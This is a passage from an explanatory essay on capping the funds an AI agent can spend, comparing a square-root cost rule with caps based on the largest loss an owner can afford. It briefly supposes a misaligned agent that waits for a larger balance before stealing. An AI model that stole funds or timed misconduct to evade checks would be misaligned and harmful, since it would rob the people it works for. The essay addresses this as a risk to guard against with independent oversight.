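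The method is more dangerous when one loss could ruin the company. Suppose a firm's agents pay suppliers $1 million a day, each refill costs $200, and the daily chance of theft is 1 in 10,000. The square-root rule gives a cap of $1.41 million, at an average cost of $283 a day. If the firm could survive a loss of $500,000 but not one of $1.41 million, that cap would give it a 3.6% chance of bankruptcy each year. A cap of $500,000 would cost an average of $450 a day, about $61,000 more a year, but a single theft would not bankrupt the firm.

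The rule recommends the larger cap because it counts bankruptcy as an ordinary loss of $1.41 million. If bankruptcy would destroy a business worth $5 million, the larger cap costs an average of $641 a day, and the smaller one is cheaper. Someone who included every consequence of a theft could therefore keep minimising average cost and still avoid ruin, but would need a good estimate of *q*.

Nobody has a good estimate of the daily chance of theft for AI agents. If an agent runs for a year without a theft, a daily chance as high as 0.8% is still plausible, because about 1 in 20 agents with that risk would also have a clean year. The true chance could also be 0.001%. With the other figures from the first example, the best cap would be $500 at the higher chance and over $14,000 at the lower. Public lists of incidents don't settle this, because they don't show how many agents were running without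 trouble.

The chance of theft may also depend on the cap. If that chance rose in proportion to the cap, and were still 0.1% a day at $1,414, the best cap would fall only to about $1,122. But attackers may respond much more abruptly. The thieves who robbed Binance spent five months preparing, which nobody would do for a wallet holding $1,414. An owner who raises a cap from $1,000 to $1 million may attract people who had no interest in the smaller wallet, so the wallet's record under the old cap is weak evidence about the new risk. The same is true if a misaligned agent waits for a larger balance before stealing.

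A cap based on the largest loss the owner can afford doesn't depend on *q*, which is a strong reason to prefer it as an upper limit. The owner still has to count everything the agent can reach, including refills, and consider how often a loss might happen, because a company that can afford to lose $20,000 once may not be able to afford it every month.

The sensible choice is to calculate both figures and use the lower one. This often costs very little. If the owner in the first example can afford to lose only $1,000, lowering the cap from $1,414 to $1,000 raises the average cost from $2.83 to $3.00 a day. When a rough estimate of *q* suggests a cap far above the affordable loss, the owner should still use the affordable loss, because the higher cap would risk the business on the least certain number in the calculation.

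The choice is harder if the owner can afford to lose only $100, because that cap costs $20.10 a day. Automating the refills might cut the cost of each from $2 to two cents, and the total to 30 cents a day. But the wallet would refill automatically ten times on an ordinary day, and a thief who emptied it each time could take about $1,100 before a daily check. To keep the loss near $100, someone or something independent of the agent would have to check its payments before every refill. If the owner can't arrange that, they need to give the agent a job that requires less spending.
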